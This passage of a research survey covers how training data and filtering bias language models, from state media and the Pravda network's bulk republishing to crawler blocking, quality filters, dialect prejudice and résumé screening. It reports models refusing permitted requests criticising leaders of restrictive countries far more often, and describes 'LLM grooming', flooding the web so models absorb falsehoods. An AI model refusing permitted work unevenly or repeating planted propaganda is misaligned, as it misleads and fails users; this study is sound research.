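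The researchers have no evidence that any government was trying to influence language models. They expect the effect to be strongest where an institution, whether or not it produces propaganda, publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, they found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way.

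### When the label on a model misleads

*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models built from the same base on ten disputed claims about the Russia-Ukraine war, asking about each in Ukrainian, Russian and English. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian propaganda least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. Four models are too few to isolate the reason, but the mix of training text and the language of the prompt seem to have mattered more than the intended audience.

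Models can also treat governments differently by refusing requests about some more often than others. In a test described by Osmonbekov (2026) in the *Fortune* article *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten commercial models for material criticising political leaders. On average, they refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones, although the testers were in Australia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so developers can evidently avoid this behaviour. The cause may be post-training rather than the source text. In nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its reasoning mentioned laws against criticising them.

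### The Pravda network

Chinese state media probably reached the models as a side effect of ordinary publishing. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that translate and republish material from Russian sources in bulk, may be a deliberate attempt to reach them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives an estimate of 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024.

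In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. The archive held 37 of its pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if one crawl had included all 40,000, they would have been one page in 50,000. The share could be far higher on a topic that few other sites cover.

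DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but it could not test whether any model has learned from them. The training data of the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

Tests with older material gave mixed results. When researchers typed in the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many sites in a Chinese network called Glassbridge left only empty pages in the archive, because they load their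 articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

The number of pages archived in a web crawl is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because developers filter the crawl before training and repeated copies of one text may matter more than many different pages. A model's failure to reproduce an article is also weak evidence that the article had no influence, since text can shift a model's answers even if the model hasn't memorised it.

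Developers can try to remove such material before training, but they may remove legitimate text with it. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared data for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda but still found plenty of it in the remaining text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics by vocabulary and deleted the topics related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This filter reduces machine bias but introduces some selection bias, because it works by subject rather than opinion and would delete a Russian critic's essay against the war along with the propaganda.

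Filtering by opinion is harder. In *SWARM* (2026), by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of those pages, because mainstream sites published such content too. The best language model did better but still made many mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of supporting pages it found with the share of the pages it flagged that were correct, was 0.73 out of 1. Smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for a page that endorsed it.

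### Training data or live search?

A chatbot that repeats a claim from the Pravda network may have learned it in training or found it in a web search while answering. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It warned of "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with falsehoods so that AI systems pick them up either way.

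Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a topic on which reputable sources have published little, so a search returns mostly poor ones. The researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeating each question several times in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that described a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

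Their results suggest that live search explains most of the citations. The source of the false claims in answers without a citation is harder to identify, because the chatbots could search the web throughout. A cleaner test would put the same questions to the same model with search switched off. The two explanations are also compatible, because a network that republishes millions of articles will be the main source on some obscure topics even if nobody planned it.

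Later audits report very different rates, probably in large part because they asked different kinds of questions. GDI deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The British think tank Demos tested five companies' models on 50 lurid stories from a fake human rights group under EU sanctions, such as a claim that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers treated the group's material as legitimate or endorsed it, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT.

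In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue that audits of this kind ask too few questions to show how common the problem is. Using an automated system to run larger audits, they found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. The rate was lower for general questions about Ukraine than for questions about the Kremlin's favoured stories. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. People are therefore unlikely to get propaganda in reply to an ordinary question about the war, though the risk is much greater if they ask about an obscure rumour.

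### How text generation exaggerates a skew

Software that always picks the most likely word makes a model's output more one-sided than its corpus, as in the example of the professors. Less extreme settings can do the same to a smaller degree. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

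Suppose the corpus favours one continuation over another by 60 to 40. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their sum, so the favoured continuation appears about 69% of the time.

| Temperature | Favoured continuation | Other continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
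| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 (always the likeliest) | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature below 1, the rarest options lose the largest share of their probability. If three continuations have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. A person who asks once can't notice this, because any of the three could have come up anyway.

Reward training can exaggerate raters' preferences through the same arithmetic. In the earlier example of the two replies, beta played the same role as temperature does here, so a low beta turned a mild preference into near-constant agreement.

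A low temperature can turn the minority view in the training text into the majority view in the output. If 40% of the relevant text expresses one view in a single stock phrase, and 60% expresses the opposite view in three different phrasings of 20% each, software that always takes the most likely option will choose the stock phrase every time. At a temperature of 0.5, the minority view still appears in 57% of answers. Real answers involve many choices of words, so the effect will rarely be this neat, but it is one reason an institution that repeats itself word for word might have more influence than its share of the text suggests.

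### Training on text that models wrote

Model-written text enters training data when crawlers collect it from the web and when developers generate it on purpose. Experiments on a problem called model collapse have tested a version of the feedback bias that Waters and Honenberger described.

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that training new models indiscriminately on model-written text can cause damage they called irreversible. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their results, rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed.

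Chance alone can produce this effect. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents, one of which describes a rare custom. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, which become the only training data for the next model. The probability that none of them mentions the custom is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no data on the custom and can't bring it back. After five generations, the probability of loss is about 73%. A low temperature speeds up the loss. At 0.5, the custom's share falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 in a single generation.

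If the developer keeps the original 100 documents and adds the new ones, the custom can't disappear from the data, but it can become rarer if the model-written documents leave it out and keep growing in number. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that accumulating real data can limit it. The proportion of real data also has to stay high enough for this to work.

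Researchers disagree about how high. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Large experiments have produced more reassuring results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on synthetic data does not necessarily make a model worse. But the type of text mattered, and mixtures that included machine-written "textbooks" led to notably worse predictions in some subject areas, especially when the total amount of data was small.

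Researchers also use the word "collapse" for different things. Some mean that a model becomes useless after repeated cycles. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. Such a model could still be useful.

An average score may be the wrong measure of bias. If a minority's customs make up 0.1% of the test text and the model's error on them doubles, the average error rises by only about 0.1%. A developer could reasonably call that training run a success, even though the model had become much worse on that subject.

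Most remedies also require control or information that a developer who crawls the web may not have. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that these remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels to check it against. Developers can avoid having to tell human and machine text apart by using an archive of web pages from before chatbots became common, but the archive contains nothing about later events.

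## Selection bias: whose text is collected and whose is filtered out

Every way of building a corpus leaves something out. An archive of old web pages, for example, omits recent events. Text is collected only if someone publishes it, a crawler finds it, and the site's owner allows copying. Software then sorts the pages by language and removes those it scores as toxic or of poor quality, and the developer decides how much of each source to use. A group that loses a little of its text at each step can end up with a very small share of the corpus.

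### Who publishes online

English is the language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Common Crawl counts pages instead of sites, which gives English a lower share. In July 2026, English had 40.6%, Turkish 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%, according to Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi's *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, gives much smaller shares for Khmer (0.009%) and Maltese (0.003%).

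These shares are not proportional to the number of speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports that English had 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, so its share of pages was more than twice its share of speakers. Arabic had 0.7% of the pages but 4.1% of the speakers, so its share of pages was about a sixth of its share of speakers.

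People who write in a second language complicate the comparison. Tagalog has about as few pages as Khmer (0.010%) because English dominates the internet in the Philippines. A model may learn a good deal about the country from English pages even if its training data contains very little Tagalog.

Page counts also don't show who wrote the text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on 32.8% of the English-only pages in an August 2026 crawl, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. Governments also supply some of the text, especially in some small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, an open multilingual corpus, to state media, along with 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 6.8% of the Khmer pages. The Chinese share is only 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese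 text. Selection bias can therefore worsen machine bias, as Waight and colleagues expected for languages with little other text.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

A crawler starts from a list of known addresses and follows the links it finds, so it tends to miss pages that few others link to. Site owners can also exclude it, mainly with a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers that may not copy the site. Compliance is voluntary, but the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied in 2025 tests.

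*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines crawler restrictions on the million most visited websites. By September 2025, 10.6% of these sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's.

News outlets blocked crawlers more often, and the rate varied with their factual reliability and political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings of 3,668 outlets. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. By political leaning, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets.

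Sites whose links are shared by voters of both American parties have only recently become more likely to block crawlers than sites shared mostly by one party's voters. In September 2022, about 3% of each group blocked Common Crawl. Three years later, 18.5% of the sites with a balanced audience blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of the partisan ones.

The change may already affect training data. In FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl, the partisan sites' share of the text rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused this, and their paper also reports much larger increases, so the direction is more certain than the size. They found no fall in FineWeb's educational quality, as the share of text a classifier rated educational rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

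A more recent figure comes from the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. In its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 41.3% of the surveyed sites block Common Crawl. The survey covers a different set of sites, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 9.5%.

People also need to know how to refuse crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports that more than 60% of the 182 professional artists surveyed had never heard of robots.txt. Large publishers, by contrast, can sell access. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and block others, so two developers who crawl the same web can collect text from different newspapers.

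Sites can also restrict copying without using robots.txt. The slides *Web crawl refusals insights from Common Crawl* describe sites that permit the crawler in robots.txt but still refuse its requests. Many others forbid copying in their terms of service. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an earlier finding that robots.txt restricted 5% of C4, an older web corpus, while terms of service restricted 45%.

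### Sorting pages by language

Developers next run software that guesses the language of each page, and they usually discard pages in languages they don't plan to support. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) gives examples of mistakes by this kind of software. One tool labelled an English reference to a Nigerian news article as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. Another labelled a list of French hotel-rating categories as Maltese, and a French blog title in alternating capitals was classed as not being language.

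Such errors do the most damage to small languages. Suppose a tool mislabels one English page in 10,000 as Maltese. English makes up 40.6% of the crawl, so the mislabeled pages would be about 0.004% of all pages, while Maltese makes up only 0.003%. More than half of a "Maltese" collection could then be English.

In *CommonLID*, the paper behind these examples, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) blame the training data. For many small languages, the only text available to train the software is religious, often a Bible translation. Software trained on scripture is poor at recognising the same language in a forum post, and one such tool is known to pick out religious pages from the web. A model trained on those pages can then learn the language mainly in a religious style.

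To measure the problem, researchers tested eight popular tools on lines of web text in 109 language varieties, labelled by speakers. No tool did well on every kind of text, and older tests had overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. The new test may also overestimate accuracy, because the researchers used existing tools to find the text, so the speakers never saw pages that every tool misses.

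### Blocklists and toxicity filters

The crudest filter is a blocklist, which removes any text containing a forbidden word. In 2021, researchers showed that C4's blocklist of sexual terms had also removed harmless writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators. A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage instead, but it can make similar mistakes, such as flagging the dialect text that Jurafsky and Martin mention.

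In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters that developers have used or documented. They took the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged in English pages from a 2024 crawl. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people than of those mentioning cisgender people, because it contains few words about transgender people.

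The percentage of sentences flagged depends heavily on the filter. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while the classifier used for Dolma, an open training corpus, flagged 8.1% of the same sentences. These percentages leave out every sentence that all four filters passed, so they don't measure how much of the writing about a group a developer would lose.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including one describing how doctors examine warts. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the filters' overall error rate. The filters also missed some hostile text, which can teach a model stereotypes.

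### How a quality classifier works

Much of the web is spam, menus and repeated legal notices. To remove it, developers train a classifier on examples they call good and score every other page by its resemblance to them. For GPT-3, released in 2020, the good examples were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The contrasting examples were random pages from Common Crawl.

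The classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight, positive if it is more typical of the good examples and negative if it is more typical of the random ones. It adds up the weights in a page and converts the total into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples, using the same formula that reward models apply to the difference between two scores. A total of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and −1 gives 27%. The calculation does not measure whether the page is accurate or well argued.

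Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. They compared 968 schools, accounting for several local conditions at once. Schools in entirely rural counties scored about 7 percentage points lower than schools in entirely urban ones. Scores were 1 point higher where local house prices were twice as high, and also where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher.

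Each effect was modest, and together the measured conditions explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had more influence. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points. Scores did not differ between reliable and unreliable news sites, so the filter was measuring writing style rather than truth.

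### Filters in recent use

Newer classifiers often learn from a language model's ratings instead of from Wikipedia. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used subset of FineWeb, a language model rated about half a million passages for educational value. A smaller model learned to imitate those ratings and applied them to the rest. Only text that scored at least 3 out of 5 was kept, which excluded roughly nine-tenths of FineWeb. The school newspaper results come from a different filter and may not apply here, but rating text for educational value could easily give low scores to jokes, gossip and family stories.

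Other filters use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Dialect is unpredictable to a model trained on little of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the usual sequence of language identification and quality filtering effectively removes minority dialects and languages with little data.

Evidence on queer slang suggests that quality filters may matter more than toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025) scored example sentences with the quality and toxicity classifiers from the Dolma pipeline and measured how well models trained on that corpus predicted the slang. The models were worse at predicting terms whose examples had low quality scores, but their performance had no significant link with toxicity scores. The quality filter may have removed sentences that the models needed to learn from, or informal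 sentences may be harder to predict anyway. Only retraining without the filter could distinguish between these explanations.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports experiments showing that quality classifiers help by removing the worst text, not because the remaining text resembles the good examples. Their scores also reflect irrelevant traits such as a document's length. If the benefit comes from removing the worst text, a developer could probably set a looser threshold and keep much of it.

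### How small differences add up

Suppose a group writes 10% of the pages in a crawl, and a quality filter keeps 20% of its pages and 40% of everyone else's. Out of 1,000 pages, the filter keeps 20 of the group's 100 and 360 of the other 900. The group's share falls from 10% to about 5% (20 of 380).

The filter has multiplied the group's odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, reducing them from 1:9 to 1:18. A second filter with the same pass rates would halve them again to 1:36, leaving the group with a 2.7% share. Both filters can have this effect without a rule about the group if its members write more often about food and less often about elections.

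Developers can offset the loss when they set the mixture weights, which determine how often training uses each source. If training uses each of the group's 20 surviving pages twice, they count as 40 out of 400, and the group is back to 10%. But the model still trains on only 20 different pages from the group, the ones that most resembled the good examples, so the repetition doesn't restore the range of what the group's members wrote.

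Public datasets are already narrower than the web. Wilson and colleagues examined the language labels on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. English-only datasets made up 57% of the labelled volume, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30%. By comparison, English accounts for 42% of Common Crawl pages.

### Languages and values in the answers

A language's share of pages is only a rough guide to how well a model handles that language. *M-GATE* notes that Korean and Arabic have fewer pages than Czech and Indonesian but get more dedicated investment from the leading AI companies. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues claim that even the most powerful models work well only for a few languages, naming English and Mandarin, but their study did not test this.

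Researchers have measured values more directly by giving models questions from the World Values Survey, an interview survey of people in many countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of five GPT models, whose answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of the survey's questions to four newer models, covering 13 combinations of language and country, from Arabic in Jordan to Spanish in Mexico. They measured the gap between a model's answer and the local population's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models answered in English with no country mentioned, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much other ways of asking narrowed the gap. A negative number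 means it grew.

| Model | Question in the local language | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question hardly helped, and with Qwen it made the match worse. Someone who asks in Hindi will not necessarily get an answer typical of India. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and cut GPT-5.4's gap by about a fifth. The improvement was largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and small on trust in institutions and democracy. Gemini's figure is less reliable because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions.

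The changes between prompts are more informative than the size of the gap. Each model gave one answer per question, while people in any country disagree with each other. If half the population chooses one end of a scale and half the other, every possible answer has a gap of 0.5. A gap of 0.3 therefore does not prove a foreign outlook.

Models seem to encode more about other countries' values than their ordinary answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined models' internal representations of 43 countries. Countries that a model represented as similar tended to have similar survey answers, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. So the training text does contain some of this information, and post-training may narrow the default answers as much as gaps in the training text do.

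### Experiments that changed the filter

A 2024 experiment changed the filter for models that learn from images and their captions. *FineVision* (2025) summarises the results: keeping only English captions raised scores on tests centred on Western countries, but weakened the models' understanding of other cultures and their performance for poorer groups. A developer who looked only at the Western tests would have considered the filter an improvement.

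Quality filters for text also improve scores on common tests. In 2024 Hugging Face reported that models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset filtered for educational text, beat those trained on every other open web dataset on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests resemble the text that the filter selects, so they are unlikely to show what the models lost through filtering.

Filtering out more text does not always improve a model, even on average. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which filtering aggressively with the GPT-3 filter made models worse at later tasks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that the best amount of text to keep depends on how much computing power is available for training. Stranisci and colleagues cite one experiment in which a toxicity filter made a model's output safer but lowered its test scores, and another that found filtering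 out words that refer to a minority could make a model work less well for that minority.

Removing a source can also have mixed effects on bias, as Yahia and colleagues found with Reddit. A developer therefore has to test a filter on the groups it might affect, not only on the average user.

### Targeted collection

Loosening a filter to recover dialect text also lets spam back in. The alternative is to search for the missing text. Since October 2024, Common Crawl has asked volunteers for links to non-English sites. By the time of an early progress report, 67 people had made 266 contributions, adding more than 4,700 links to the crawler's starting list. That is a very small number compared with the billions of pages in a crawl, but each link can lead the crawler to many others. In Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) says the organisation's work increasingly focuses on overlooked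 languages.

Other projects choose their sources by hand. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection that prioritizes Dutch. Its developers mostly chose curated and moderated sources and avoided Reddit and Common Crawl, which they considered likely to contain offensive or outdated opinions. This gives them more control over discriminatory text, but it may also exclude the casual writing that quality filters remove, since few people edit and archive their everyday Dutch.

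A language can have a large corpus and still lack certain kinds of text. Mortazavi and colleagues point out that Persian already has a public corpus of 72.9 billion tokens. Clinical notes, contracts, private conversation and regional speech remain scarce, as do labelled examples and the human preferences that developers use in post-training. Another crawl of Persian news sites would supply none of this. Almost a fifth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 come from state media, so a larger crawl might just collect more official text unless someone also looks for books, recordings and community archives.

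## Discriminatory sources: how prejudice in text reaches answers and decisions

A corpus can contain plenty of text about a group and still give a false or demeaning picture of it. Some of this text is openly hostile, but much of it isn't. A model learns from how often words occur together, so it can pick up a stereotype from a thousand polite articles in which every chief executive is a man, even if no article states the stereotype.

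### Stereotypes that don't need a label

Suppose a corpus describes 4% of the people in one group as lazy, and 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that 90% of the people with a certain first name belong to that group. A model that knew only the name, and predicted from these frequencies, would link it to laziness at a rate of

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 1% = 3.7%.

Naming the group would give 4%, so leaving it out makes little difference. This holds even if no sentence in the corpus calls a person with that name lazy. The calculation is also the same whether the 4% comes from careful observation or from jokes.

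Other clues work in the same way, and they remain on a résumé after the name is deleted. A dialect can indicate race, and so can an address where neighbourhoods are segregated. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, cite earlier research in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained words such as "repaired" and "competed".

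*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested one such clue by adding a college alumni group to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over identical candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can also indicate prestige and region, but the preference shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, so race was probably a large part of the reason.

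### Women's ages in pictures, text and résumés

Most stereotypes are hard to check against the facts because people disagree about how to measure traits such as intelligence. Stereotypes about age are easier to check. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so a source that makes working women look younger than working men distorts reality.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men on average in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They hired 6,392 people to judge the age and gender of faces in Google Images results for 3,495 social categories, such as doctors and neighbours. Because the judges could have been biased, they also used photographs of celebrities whose real ages were public. Female celebrities were 6.5 years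 younger than male ones on the film site IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

Celebrities are not typical workers, so the comparison with the census matters more. That comparison is by industry because the census does not publish age by gender for each occupation. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images showed the men as older. The age gap also tended to be wider in jobs with higher pay and status, although the correlations were weak (about 0.1).

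The same pattern appeared in text. GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated the more male categories with older age (correlation 0.87). Eight other language models gave similar results.

An experiment with 459 Americans tested whether the pictures affect people. Some participants searched for images of occupations, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then estimated the average age of workers in various jobs. The control group guessed that workers were about 2.2 years younger in jobs they thought of as female. Image search added to this existing belief. Among people who had just found a picture of a worker, the gap in estimated age between jobs pictured with a woman and jobs pictured with a man was about 0.8 years larger.

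Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names. They chose names similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less relevant experience.

When the same model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Men's extra gain was small, at about 0.04 points per year of age, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men, so the disadvantage fell on older women in particular, and a test that compared only the average scores of men and women could have missed it.

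The distortion is in the same direction in web images, in models trained on web text and in ChatGPT's résumés, which makes the training data a likely source. The researchers did not change ChatGPT's training data, so this isn't proof, and they leave the causes to future work. The distortion also appears in newer image generators. *Strike a POSE* (2026) compared women and men in 80 combinations of occupation and generator, with prompts that never mentioned age. Women looked younger in 79 of them, by averages of 1.8 to 9.1 years.

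### Passing one bias test and failing another

An explicit bias test names a group and asks a question whose prejudiced answer is easy to recognise. For example, it may describe two unemployed people, one Black and one White, and ask which of them didn't work hard enough. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 did well on such tests. When a question didn't give enough information to answer it, 98% of GPT-4's responses noted this.

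They then adapted a psychological test that measures implicit bias indirectly, by recording how quickly people pair groups with words. In the version for language models, the model is given a list of words and told to write one of two group labels beside each. The score is the share of one label's words that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the other label, minus 1. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every label fits the stereotype.

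In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "boy" and "girl". It gave girls seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and boys seven, five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another example, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models from 2023 and early 2024. They also asked the models to decide which of two people should take which of two roles. After writing profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. It was much less biased when it judged one person at a time. For example, it said yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science.

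These tests can make a weak association look strong. The model has to label every word and cannot choose "neither", so a slight preference can decide every choice, as it can in low-temperature text generation. A score of 1 therefore measures consistency rather than the strength of the association, and Bai and colleagues warn against comparing it with human scores.

The word test did help predict decisions. When the score rose from 0 to 1, the odds of a stereotyped decision were multiplied by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But the decisions closely resembled the word lists, and GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second. The link between test scores and decisions is probably weaker in ordinary use.

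### Dialect prejudice

In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same intent, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about each writer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but associated the dialect with negative traits. The contrast was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newer models trained on human feedback.

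Newer models have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short texts that differed only in dialect. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to judge the dialect version professional and 31 points less likely to judge its writer hireable. All 19 models showed both differences, and 16 also rated the writer as less intelligent.

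Some of the gap in answers about professionalism may arise because many people use "professional" to mean standard English, but that doesn't explain the gap in answers about intelligence. Törnberg used only 15 self-introductions for these questions and applied the dialect's features systematically, so the gaps could be smaller for everyday writing.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 real tweets in African American English, each with a standard English version written by hired workers. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Dialect bias was larger when a model saw both versions together than when it rated each alone, consistent with Bai and colleagues' findings on decisions. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias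 than a test that rates applicants one at a time would suggest.

### Screening résumés by similarity

Some hiring software ranks résumés against a job description with an embedding model, a retriever that compares texts as lists of numbers. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) points out that any bias in these numbers affects the ranking before the employer's own rules apply. If that bias keeps a candidate off the shortlist, a fair interviewer has no chance to correct it.

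Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models on nine occupations, using 554 real résumés with names added. For each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation, they checked whose résumés made up the 10% closest to the job descriptions. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9%, and women's in 11.1%. In comparisons between Black men and White men, White men had the advantage in every test.

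The result depended heavily on which names Wilson and Caliskan used. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large web corpus as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the US population. When they chose equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of what looked like a racial preference may have been a preference for familiar words. That preference can still do harm, because real applicants' names aren't equally common.

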